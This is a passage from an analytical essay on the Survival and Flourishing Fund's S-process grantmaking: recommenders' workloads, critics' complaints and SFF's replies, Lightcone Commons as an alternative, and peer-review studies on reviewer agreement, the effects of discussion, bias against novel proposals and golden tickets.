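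One applicant's side of such a discussion is also public. Some recommenders objected that the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters had not lowered its estimate of the risk of nuclear war to account for the years that had passed without one. Mowshowitz thinks the objection cost the group a substantial sum, although its grant was still large. The group replied that the study it relied on had already made the adjustment. It later lowered its estimate anyway, but maintained that its work was still highly cost-effective.

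#### Who got investigated

The recommenders had little time for research. They investigated only some applicants, usually alone and not for many hours, and Mowshowitz says that some six- and seven-figure grants were based on remarkably little research. For the rest, recommenders relied on what they already thought of the organisation, what earlier funders had decided, and whether someone they trusted knew the people. He later worried that he had rejected PrivateARPA, a proposal to revive ambitious science, based on other people's impressions.

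Agreement that forms this way is weaker than it looks, because six favourable curves may all rest on one colleague's few hours of work or on a reputation that nobody has checked. The shortage of time also favoured applicants with familiar plans and a record of small, concrete results over those attempting something important that would probably fail, although SFF's stated strategy of hits-based giving calls for the reverse.

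Money was plentiful enough that no single recommender would have spent the whole budget, so an applicant mainly had to convince one recommender that funding it was better than saving the money. Mowshowitz describes the test as mostly pass or fail. An enthusiastic supporter could bring a larger grant, but mild approval was often enough to get one. Funding an applicant on one person's mild approval fits SFF's aim of not requiring agreement, but it involves little conviction.

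### When good applications outran the money

In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) recalls struggling to find worthy applications in 2021, then finding an abundance in 2024 and even more in 2025, when many organisations were outgrowing what the round could support. When recommenders can't fund every good applicant, they have to rank them, so mild approval counts for much less.

His choices show how separate budgets let recommenders specialise. In both rounds he gave low priority to training programmes and to organisations that mainly support other organisations, partly because he expected colleagues to fund them. He concentrated on groups that influence AI policy and on unconventional technical research. Among the 2024 applicants he was free to fund, he most favoured the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI and given up what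 looked like most of his wealth to keep the right to criticise the company.

SFF hopes for this kind of conviction, but recommenders who specialise also have to guess what their colleagues will support. If the others had expected Mowshowitz to cover training programmes, those programmes could have been underfunded even if everyone thought them worthwhile. The draft simulation reduces this risk by showing such gaps early enough to fix them.

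He had no more time than before. Although he worked well beyond the required hours in 2024 and 2025, he says he still had to rely heavily on heuristics because he could not seriously investigate every promising applicant. Reputations therefore probably kept much of their 2021 influence, even though the bar for a grant had risen.

### Thirty hours for two hundred applications

In the 2026 round, Mowshowitz had better tools (including AI tools), more money and much better opportunities to fund, but he thought the process "was clearly breaking down" under the number of applications. Although he already knew the procedure and many of the applicants, and took extensive notes, he could not keep over 200 applications in his head. He has sometimes spent several times the nominal 30 hours. Much of the required time goes to small tasks and to returning to every application more than once, which he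 found fairly unproductive.

The harshest account of that round is *SFF is very suboptimal*, by a first-time recommender on the Main Track. A colleague calls the author Zach in the comments. He is very probably Zach Stein-Perlman, who researches priorities for philanthropy and previously ran AI Lab Watch. If so, he had also been on the receiving side of the process, since AI Lab Watch received a recommendation in 2025.

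He says that the compulsory tasks alone took far more than 30 hours. One was to glance at 150 to 200 applications in an hour, about 20 seconds each, and score them from 0 to 4 for interest. Recommenders also had to evaluate at least 50 applications. Spending 36 minutes on each would use up all 30 hours, leaving no time for meetings, skimming or reading colleagues' notes.

The critic read no application in full, and says that recommenders often worked from AI summaries. The summaries save time, but recommenders who read the same one will share any mistakes in it. Their curves will agree more than if each had read the applications independently.

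He adds that recommenders who put in more hours tend to get larger budgets. A recommender's influence on the grants therefore depends partly on how much free time they have.

#### The reply from Survival and Flourishing Corp

The head of Survival and Flourishing Corp, identified in the post only as Ethan, responded to many of these points in the comments on *SFF is very suboptimal*.

| Complaint | Reply |
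|---|---|
| A bug at first made it impossible to finish skimming the applications | The known bug affected three applications, and staff fixed it within a day of hearing about it |
| The software regularly deleted changes to notes | The edit log showed one note that had reverted to an earlier version and three cut short, all recoverable |
| AI gave the applications confusing names | Staff chose the short names by hand, because many organisations have similar names |
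| The work was poorly divided | Recommenders used the app to mark their interests and claim applications for closer study |
| SFF apparently doesn't interview users | It does, and would benefit from doing more |

He also said that the required workload was the same as in 2025, apart from about 80 more applications to skim. That supports part of the complaint, because Mowshowitz was already working well beyond the required hours in 2025.

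The corrections address details but not the main problem, the number of applications. Mowshowitz calls the critic's specific points valid but still views SFF positively overall. Another recommender from the round endorsed the whole post. The critic predicted that at least three of the other five Main Track recommenders would call their experience negative overall, but no survey has tested this.

### Curves that misstated opinions

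Problems with the curves are more serious than awkward software because the allocation depends entirely on the curves. The critic says that many recommenders misunderstood the curves they drew. One experienced colleague's curves all fell to zero by $1.7 million, implying that no applicant could use more than that. After the critic objected, the colleague extended the curves for some applicants. The recommender who endorsed the post thinks they may be the colleague in this example, and says the limit made more sense in context.

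If the curves were close to straight lines, such a limit would also shrink grants well below it. Suppose an applicant could use $4 million, and the money runs out when a dollar is worth half the applicant's first-dollar value. A curve that ends at $4 million yields a grant of $2 million, but one that ends at $1.7 million yields only $850,000. Setting the same limit for every applicant spreads the money more evenly and hides strong preferences. In this case, a colleague's objection during discussion led the recommender to express conviction.

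The critic suspects that several recommenders also left the settings for matching pledges at their defaults, because SFF explained the details only at the very end.

He also thinks recommenders pay too little attention to how long an applicant's savings will last and to what other funders are doing. Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, covers the full costs of some organisations and is often happy for other donors to give elsewhere. The software accounts for grants from other recommenders, but it accounts for outside money only if recommenders build it into their curves. If they forget, well-known organisations that already have a large backer are likely to get too much.

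#### Newcomers and returning recommenders

*SFF is very suboptimal* attributes many of these mistakes to inexperience. Most recommenders, including the author, had never done the job before. They received little training and lacked much of what professional grantmakers know about particular organisations. Nobody was responsible for following an applicant from year to year.

A correction from SFF's side, posted under the critic's companion essay, *Considerations against s-process philanthropy*, states that three to six of a round's six to twelve recommenders have usually served before, and that paid staff and 30 to 40 long-standing speculators also preserve knowledge between rounds. Three of the nine recommenders named in 2025 had also been named in 2024, which fits the lower end of the three-to-six range. Both sides may be right, since a panel with three or four returning members can still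 consist mostly of newcomers.

New recommenders bring opinions that the last panel didn't have, which makes unusual grants more likely. But people who lack time and background knowledge have more reason to trust reputations, and this moves them back toward what others already think.

#### What the critic concedes

Despite his complaints, the critic expects the grants themselves to be moderately good. He guesses that they achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same money, and thinks SFF does substantial good overall. He based these views on earlier rounds and on the design, because Tallinn had not yet decided the 2026 grants.

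He also credits SFF with staying responsive to Tallinn's opinions, because no recommender gains lasting power over the money. Mowshowitz, by contrast, emphasises that Tallinn created SFF largely to take donation decisions out of his own hands, so that he could truthfully say he didn't make them and stop worrying that everyone he met was fundraising. The two accounts are compatible if Tallinn mostly chooses which recommenders to trust and lets them choose among the applicants. A single enthusiastic recommender could then get funding for an applicant Tallinn has never heard of, but only while Tallinn still trusts that recommender.

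### The application form and the wait

Applicants and their advisers complain most about the paperwork. Habryka told Chen that he had tried for years to get the form fixed. He said applicants have to enter answers in several places and can lose a grant by forgetting one. Chen had applied on behalf of Manifund, a funding platform that several other projects had asked to act as their fiscal sponsor. Chen called the process the most complicated he had ever seen, though he praised SFF for letting grantees decide how to spend the money and for the relatively quick Speculation Grants.

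Expectations about application length differ by field. One commenter on the post *SFF is very suboptimal* was used to writing applications of over 100 pages for the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, and found SFF's form much easier. The post describes the Speculation Grant request as a second application that makes people explain an urgency they may not have. The head of Survival and Flourishing Corp replied that the request is part of the same form and that the question about urgency is optional. He also defended the form's length, saying that a shorter one would attract more low-effort applications to compete with the serious ones.

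A long application form is most burdensome for people asking for small sums. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* is by an adviser who has helped several organisations raise about $2 million in total, some of it from the funders under review. The adviser gives SFF one of the review's most favourable verdicts and thinks it funds most of the really useful work. The main criticism is that SFF handles individual researchers badly, although many of the cheapest good opportunities come from them.

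Someone replying from SFF's side counted about four individuals among those funded in the latest round and suggested that Speculation Grants already meet this need. The adviser welcomed those grants, but pointed out that even requesting a small one means filling in the burdensome form and commits the round to a full evaluation. An unknown researcher with one enthusiastic supporter stands to gain the most from a process that favours strong support, but is also among the most likely to give up on the form.

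Successful applicants wait about five months from the deadline to the decision. The critic points out that plans change in that time, and that a project may need a year of funding in hand before it can start or expand. Applicants also can't easily plan around a likely grant, because even recommenders have little idea of the final amounts until the funder decides.

### What a temporary panel finds difficult

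*Considerations against s-process philanthropy* compares the S-process with a foundation to which a donor gives money and general directions. The essay attributes most of SFF's faults to poor execution, but it also lists things that foundations do more easily, such as moving quickly, funding sensitive work in private, promising future support, and making grants on condition that the grantee does something or stops doing it. An S-process recommender can tell a grantee what they want, but the grantee doesn't know whether that recommender will have any influence next year.

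SFF mostly chooses among projects that apply, though foundations can also decide that a project should exist and look for people to run it. One commenter has tried this in reprogenetics, technology for influencing the genes of future children, and says that each such grant takes days or even months of work. That work is hard to justify without a reasonably firm promise of money. Speculators can do some of it because they have standing budgets, but according to another comment, those budgets are too small for biology, where grants often run to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

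The essay and Habryka disagree about how recommenders behave when a funder is watching. The essay argues that they will tell the funder what he wants to hear and recommend grants he will be happy with, perhaps more than foundation staff do, because they compete openly for his money. Habryka replies that a foundation's employees share a reputation, so they present a united front, whereas evaluators with different outlooks criticise one another.

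His argument depends on the outlooks really being different, but Mowshowitz's experience in 2021 suggests that they may not be. He thought his central concerns mostly failed to get through to colleagues who reasoned differently. Even so, the essay accepts the main claim for the S-process, that funding the best work according to each of several perspectives is generally a good idea. It adds that foundations tend to become cautious and settle on one viewpoint.

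### Habryka's alternative

Habryka shares the critic's view that the method is better than SFF's use of it. He told Chen that it was "insane" to want every recommender to read every application, because people should be able to skip subjects they know nothing about, such as biodefence. In the comments on *Lightcone Commons*, someone from SFF's side pointed out that recommenders only have to skim each one. Habryka answered that he had meant this skimming, plus a closer investigation of each application by at least one person. So the remaining dispute is whether skimming 200 applications is worth the time.

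He also describes the organisers as risk-averse and too opinionated about which grants to allow, citing their restrictions on advocacy groups. If he is right, some of the limits on conviction come from SFF's management and would remain no matter how independently the recommenders drew their curves.

Lightcone Commons opened for applications in July 2026, with August 23 as the first deadline and late October as the target for recommendations. It uses the same basic method, but Habryka changed many of the rules around it.

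| | SFF in 2026 | Lightcone Commons |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | One Main Round a year, plus theme rounds | A round every three months |
| From deadline to recommendations | About five months | About two months |
| Entry to a round | A Speculation Grant, or whitelisting by a recommender | Any application, and evaluators can add organisations that didn't apply |
| Required reading | Skim everything and form an opinion on 50 | Evaluators choose |
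| Meetings | Required | Optional |
| Matching pledges | The software raises the applicant's curves | Evaluators decide what a pledge is worth |
| Tracks and theme rounds | Three tracks and three theme rounds | None |

The application has only four required sections, and applicants can edit their answers after submitting them. Donors also have the option of giving chosen people a budget for immediate grants. If the next round funds the same project, the first part of that funding repays the budget. Habryka says he won't give evaluators or donors a way to block one another's grants, although his organisation may refuse to handle a payment itself.

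Most of these changes favour evaluators who act on conviction. One evaluator can bring in an applicant without a speculator's help, and can spend all their time on a field they know well. Having more donors should also help, because if one distrusts an evaluator with unusual taste, another may still back them. The tentative list for the first round had $10 million from Tallinn (on condition that others gave as much), about $5 million from Moskovitz, and smaller sums from two funds and several individuals.

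Other features could make evaluators' judgments more similar. Staff give each application several ratings of one to five stars before evaluators read it, and all evaluators and donors can see one another's priorities by default. These features save effort, but they also give everyone the same first impression.

The platform asks evaluators for at least 40 to 50 hours at the start and 20 to 30 hours for each round, so a newcomer who took part for a year would spend at least 100 hours. Donors pay evaluators a fee of 2% of the money they direct, on top of the grants. An evaluator who directed $3 million, close to the 2025 average at SFF, would earn $60,000. The fee makes careful investigation more affordable, but evaluators also earn more when donors like their recommendations.

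## What experiments on other grant panels show

Participants can describe what the S-process did in their round, but not what the same applications would have received under other rules. An experiment could show this, for instance by sending the same applications to several panels, but nobody seems to have published one on the S-process. The closest evidence comes from science funding, mostly in medicine, where panels usually average their reviewers' scores.

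### How far reviewers of one application agree

SFF lets a single recommender direct money, so it matters how much one opinion reveals about an applicant. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed about 89,000 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They estimated that 18% to 29% of the variation in scores comes from differences between applications, a share called the *reliability* of a single review. The rest comes from who the reviewers were and how they happened to read each application.

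Averaging helps. If one review has reliability r, the mean of k independent reviews has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The funders would need between 8 and 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common threshold for "good" reliability. On average they had three to five. Twelve would be enough at three of the four funders, which suggests that SFF's Synthetic Mean Recommender could be a fairly stable measure of group opinion. But the formula assumes independent opinions, so the average of twelve recommenders who share notes and read the same AI summaries is less reliable than it predicts.

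One reviewer's enthusiasm is a much weaker signal. If a reviewer scores an application two points above the usual score, these reliabilities imply that the average colleague would score it only about 0.4 to 0.6 points above. Hesselberg and colleagues consider it unacceptable for a funding decision to depend more on the reviewer than on the application. SFF deliberately accepts a good deal of this dependence. That is reasonable if lone supporters often notice something their colleagues missed, but reliability can't show whether they do, because it measures agreement rather than correctness.

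The S-process ignores the scale of each recommender's numbers, which removes the difference between generous and strict evaluators. In the Norwegian data, removing that difference reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%. Most disagreement came from particular people reading particular applications differently, which separate value curves don't fix. Subject experts disagreed about 15% more than other reviewers, while reviewers assigned to examine the application in depth disagreed about 6% less. These are correlations, and experts may have received the hardest cases, but the results suggest that giving recommenders more time would increase agreement more than choosing more specialized ones.

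Agreement also depends on the quality of the applications. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016) examined whether pairs of reviewers put an application on the same side of a hypothetical funding line. Pairs agreed on 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the best ones. Part of the gap arises because the fundable scores covered a narrow range, so a small difference in scores could put two reviewers on opposite sides of the line.

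In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) concluded that the result of an application to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposed research. But studies like this can understate reviewers' reliability if they use only strong applications. According to *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* (2024), seven earlier studies put the reliability of several reviewers' combined scores between 0.00 and 0.50, but some of those studies had left out the weaker applications. Data covering the full range of application quality gave a reliability of about 0.6.

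SFF's speculators remove most weak applications before the recommenders start. Recommenders should therefore disagree often about the remaining ones, even if they would agree on which applicants in the full pool were hopeless. However, high agreement is possible after a strict selection. In *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015) found high agreement among the groups of about three experts who assess applications for these European research fellowships and training grants, both before and after the experts conferred.

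### What discussion does to opinions

SFF's recommenders meet several times before their curves lock. In *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’* (2017), Pier, Raclaw and colleagues tested the effect of such meetings by having several panels assess the same applications. They recruited 42 experienced NIH reviewers, divided them into four mock panels and gave them 25 real applications for cancer research. Each panel assigned three reviewers to an application, discussed the better-scoring half and then scored again.

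The table shows agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

| Scores compared | Within a panel | Between panels |
|---|---|---|
| The three assigned reviewers, before the meeting | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| The same reviewers, after discussion | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Everyone on the panel, after discussion | 0.67 | −0.05 |

Discussion brought scores closer together within each panel but further apart between panels. One application finished with a score of 21 from one panel and 50 from another, on a scale where 10 is the best score and 90 the worst. In one transcript, all three reviewers had settled on a 4 when the chair remarked that this was a very high score, given the serious concerns they had raised. Within a few moments, all three had changed it to a 5.

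The comparison between panels is weaker evidence than the comparison within them, because only 12 applications were discussed by more than one panel. But its result is consistent with an earlier Finnish trial that Pier and colleagues describe, in which two panels assessed the same 65 applications and discussion did not make their scores more reliable.

SFF recommenders who end a meeting in agreement may therefore have settled on a view that next year's group would not share. Separate budgets don't prevent this, because a supporter who yields to the others lowers their own curve.

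#### Whether criticism moves people more than praise

At a meeting, reviewers hear arguments and also feel social pressure. In *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (2021), Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues removed both to isolate the effect of seeing other people's scores. In two real grant competitions at an American medical school, 369 evaluators scored 97 proposals online. The researchers then showed most of them an invented range of scores, said it came from other reviewers, and let them change their own. The evaluators did not know who the applicants or the other evaluators were.

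Evaluators who saw scores lower than their own cut their scores by 0.76 points relative to evaluators who saw similar scores, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45 points relative to the same group. One competition used a scale from 1 to 8 and the other a scale from 1 to 9. Evaluators who saw lower scores also wrote more about the proposal's merits in explaining their decisions, and they often reported weaknesses they had missed.

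This difference may overstate the power of criticism, because people who had started with high scores mostly saw lower ones, and people who had started with low scores mostly saw higher ones. Among evaluators with middling scores, who could have seen either, the changes were −0.63 after lower scores and +0.56 after higher ones, too close in size to tell apart. The gap was wider, at −0.91 and +0.51, when Lane and colleagues compared reviews by the same evaluator. The experiments therefore show clearly that evaluators change their scores in response to other people's, but the evidence that low scores have a larger effect is weaker.

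Even modest changes to scores can alter who wins. When Lane and colleagues looked separately at the cases where the invented scores happened to match the other reviewers' real opinions, they found that the revised scores would have replaced four of the ten winners in one competition and two of the five in the other.

SFF's formula is more forgiving than a fixed number of prizes, except near the cut-off. If criticism lowers the value a supporter assigns to the first dollar from 10 to 9 on a straight-line curve, and the money runs out when a dollar is worth 5, the grant falls by only about 11%.

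SFF may be able to measure the effect of its own meetings. If the app keeps the first-draft curves, SFF could compare them with the locked curves to see how often an applicant lost its only supporter.

### How panels treat novel proposals

SFF's preference for conviction rests on the assumption that ordinary panels undervalue unusual work. The best-designed test of this is *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016). At an American medical school, 142 researchers scored, from 1 to 10, 150 short proposals on hormone-related diseases. Each researcher received 15 proposals at random, without the applicants' names, for a total of 2,130 scores.

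A librarian labelled every proposal with standard medical keywords. Boudreau and colleagues then measured each proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the published literature. In a linear estimate, the most novel proposal scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel. But a little novelty raised the score, and the penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals. An earlier version, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (2012), reports that each standard deviation of novelty lowered a proposal's rank by an average of 4.5 percentile points, or about seven places out of 150.

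Reviewers were randomly assigned to proposals, but the proposals' novelty was not randomized. Boudreau and colleagues controlled for the topic, the applicant's publication record and features of the text, using the 689 scores for which they had this information. They could not rule out that very novel proposals really are worse on average.

#### Whether separate budgets would help

Reviewers in the study by Boudreau and colleagues generally scored novel proposals lower than ordinary ones, but the scores were no more spread out, and there was no sign of an unusually keen minority. These results don't support the argument in *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) that averaging is especially bad for novel work because novelty divides reviewers, making consistently high ratings less likely.

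Separate budgets can still help in that situation. Suppose twelve recommenders independently score two applicants. The conventional applicant's scores average 6 and the novel applicant's average 5, both with a standard deviation of 2. The table compares a rule that funds an applicant if its average score exceeds 5.5 with a rule that funds it if anyone scores it above 8.7. Each rule funds about one of the two applicants on average.

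| Chance of funding | Average score decides | One high score is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional applicant | 81% | 67% |
| Novel applicant | 19% | 32% |

Letting one person decide shrinks the conventional applicant's advantage from about four to one to about two to one. Some advantage remains because an applicant that everyone likes a little less is also less likely to find a passionate supporter.

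#### Experts are harsher

Because Boudreau and colleagues assigned proposals to evaluators at random, they could also show that evaluators are stricter about subjects they know. Evaluators whose research was closest to a proposal scored it about a point lower than those whose research was most distant. Boudreau and colleagues think this is because experts notice more flaws. Ranking the 150 proposals only by their closest experts' scores moved each one by about 32 places on average, though some of that movement must be noise from using fewer scores.

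This is a concern for a process in which the keenest supporter matters most, because the person most excited by an application in biology or hardware may be the one who knows least about it. Averaging does not solve the problem either if most of the panel lacks the relevant knowledge. The S-process relies on knowledgeable colleagues to speak up before the curves lock, which is a good reason to hold meetings even though they tend to push people towards agreement.

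### Golden tickets

A few science funders let a reviewer override the panel. *Wildcard in the review panel* (Feliciani, 2026) describes a *golden ticket*, which lets a reviewer choose one proposal per funding call for direct funding. A reviewer would normally use it on a promising proposal that the rest of the panel may rate poorly because it is risky or obscure.

The Villum Experiment, a Danish programme for unconventional research in science and technology, has used golden tickets since 2017. In *Villum Experiment 2025* (2025), the Villum Foundation says it avoids consensus because panels may exclude ideas that look unripe or naive at first, which is much the same reason SFF gives. Under the rules in *Villum Experiment selection process* (2025), three of the panel's 21 members rate each anonymous application independently. Every member can also cast one decisive vote, and the foundation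 tries to fund every application that receives one, provided it passes a check of the applicants' CVs.

| | Villum golden ticket | Speculation Grant | SFF recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| What one person can fund | One grant of up to DKK 2 million, about $300,000 | Grants within the speculator's budget | About $2.6 million in grants, on average, in 2025 |
| Applicant's identity | Hidden | Known | Known |
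| Contact with other evaluators | No deliberation | Speculators tell one another their decisions | Several meetings |
| Who can still stop the grant | The foundation | SFF | Tallinn |

Speculation Grants are closer to golden tickets, since each needs only one approval. A recommender has far more power than a golden ticket gives a reviewer, and can use it on many applicants at once. An advantage of the Danish version is that reviewers have only one ticket and must save it for the application they care about most, so a ticket is better evidence of conviction than most SFF grants.

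Few results are available. Aarhus University set out to study what the programme funds and how the research turns out, and the Villum Foundation warned that it would take some years to learn whether the programme produces new ideas. In Aarhus University's *Experiential affordances of research grant conditions*, 24 grant recipients described mainstream funding as conservative and controlling. Recipients have a reason to like the programme that chose them, and their views can't show that their projects were bolder or better than those a normal panel would have picked.

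Even a strong result for the whole programme would be hard to attribute to the tickets, because the reviewers also don't know who the applicants are and don't deliberate (Madsen, Mongeon and Schneider, 2025, *Gender Disparity in Funding Rates in Double-Blind Grant Peer Review*). A useful test would compare projects that won through a ticket with those that won on their scores and those that narrowly missed funding. SFF could similarly compare grants with one supporter and grants with many, but it would first have to start tracking what grantees achieve.

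### How SFF differs from a science panel

Most of these reviewers judged a few pages about a single project. SFF's recommenders more often decide whether an organisation should continue or grow, and they can look at what it has already done. Past work is easier to judge than a plan, so one recommender's opinion may be more reliable than one reviewer's score. Novelty also means something different at SFF, because an organisation can propose another year of the same work and still be unusual in its field.

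Recommenders also know many of the applicants. That might reverse the finding about harsh experts, which comes from reviewers who saw no names. Boudreau and colleagues contrast it with Danielle Li's study of real NIH committees, whose members knew who was applying. Applicants who cited a committee member's work were more likely to win funding. Li's evidence suggests that the committees partly favoured people close to them, but also judged those people's research more accurately. Both effects are likely in a field as small as AI safety.

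Evaluators in the experiments by Lane and Boudreau were anonymous and winners were chosen by average score, so nobody had to defend an odd choice to the funder. At SFF, a recommender who expects questions from Tallinn may investigate an unusual applicant more carefully instead of just playing it down. The effect probably depends on how he has treated unusual choices before, and evaluators in the experiments had no such history with a funder.
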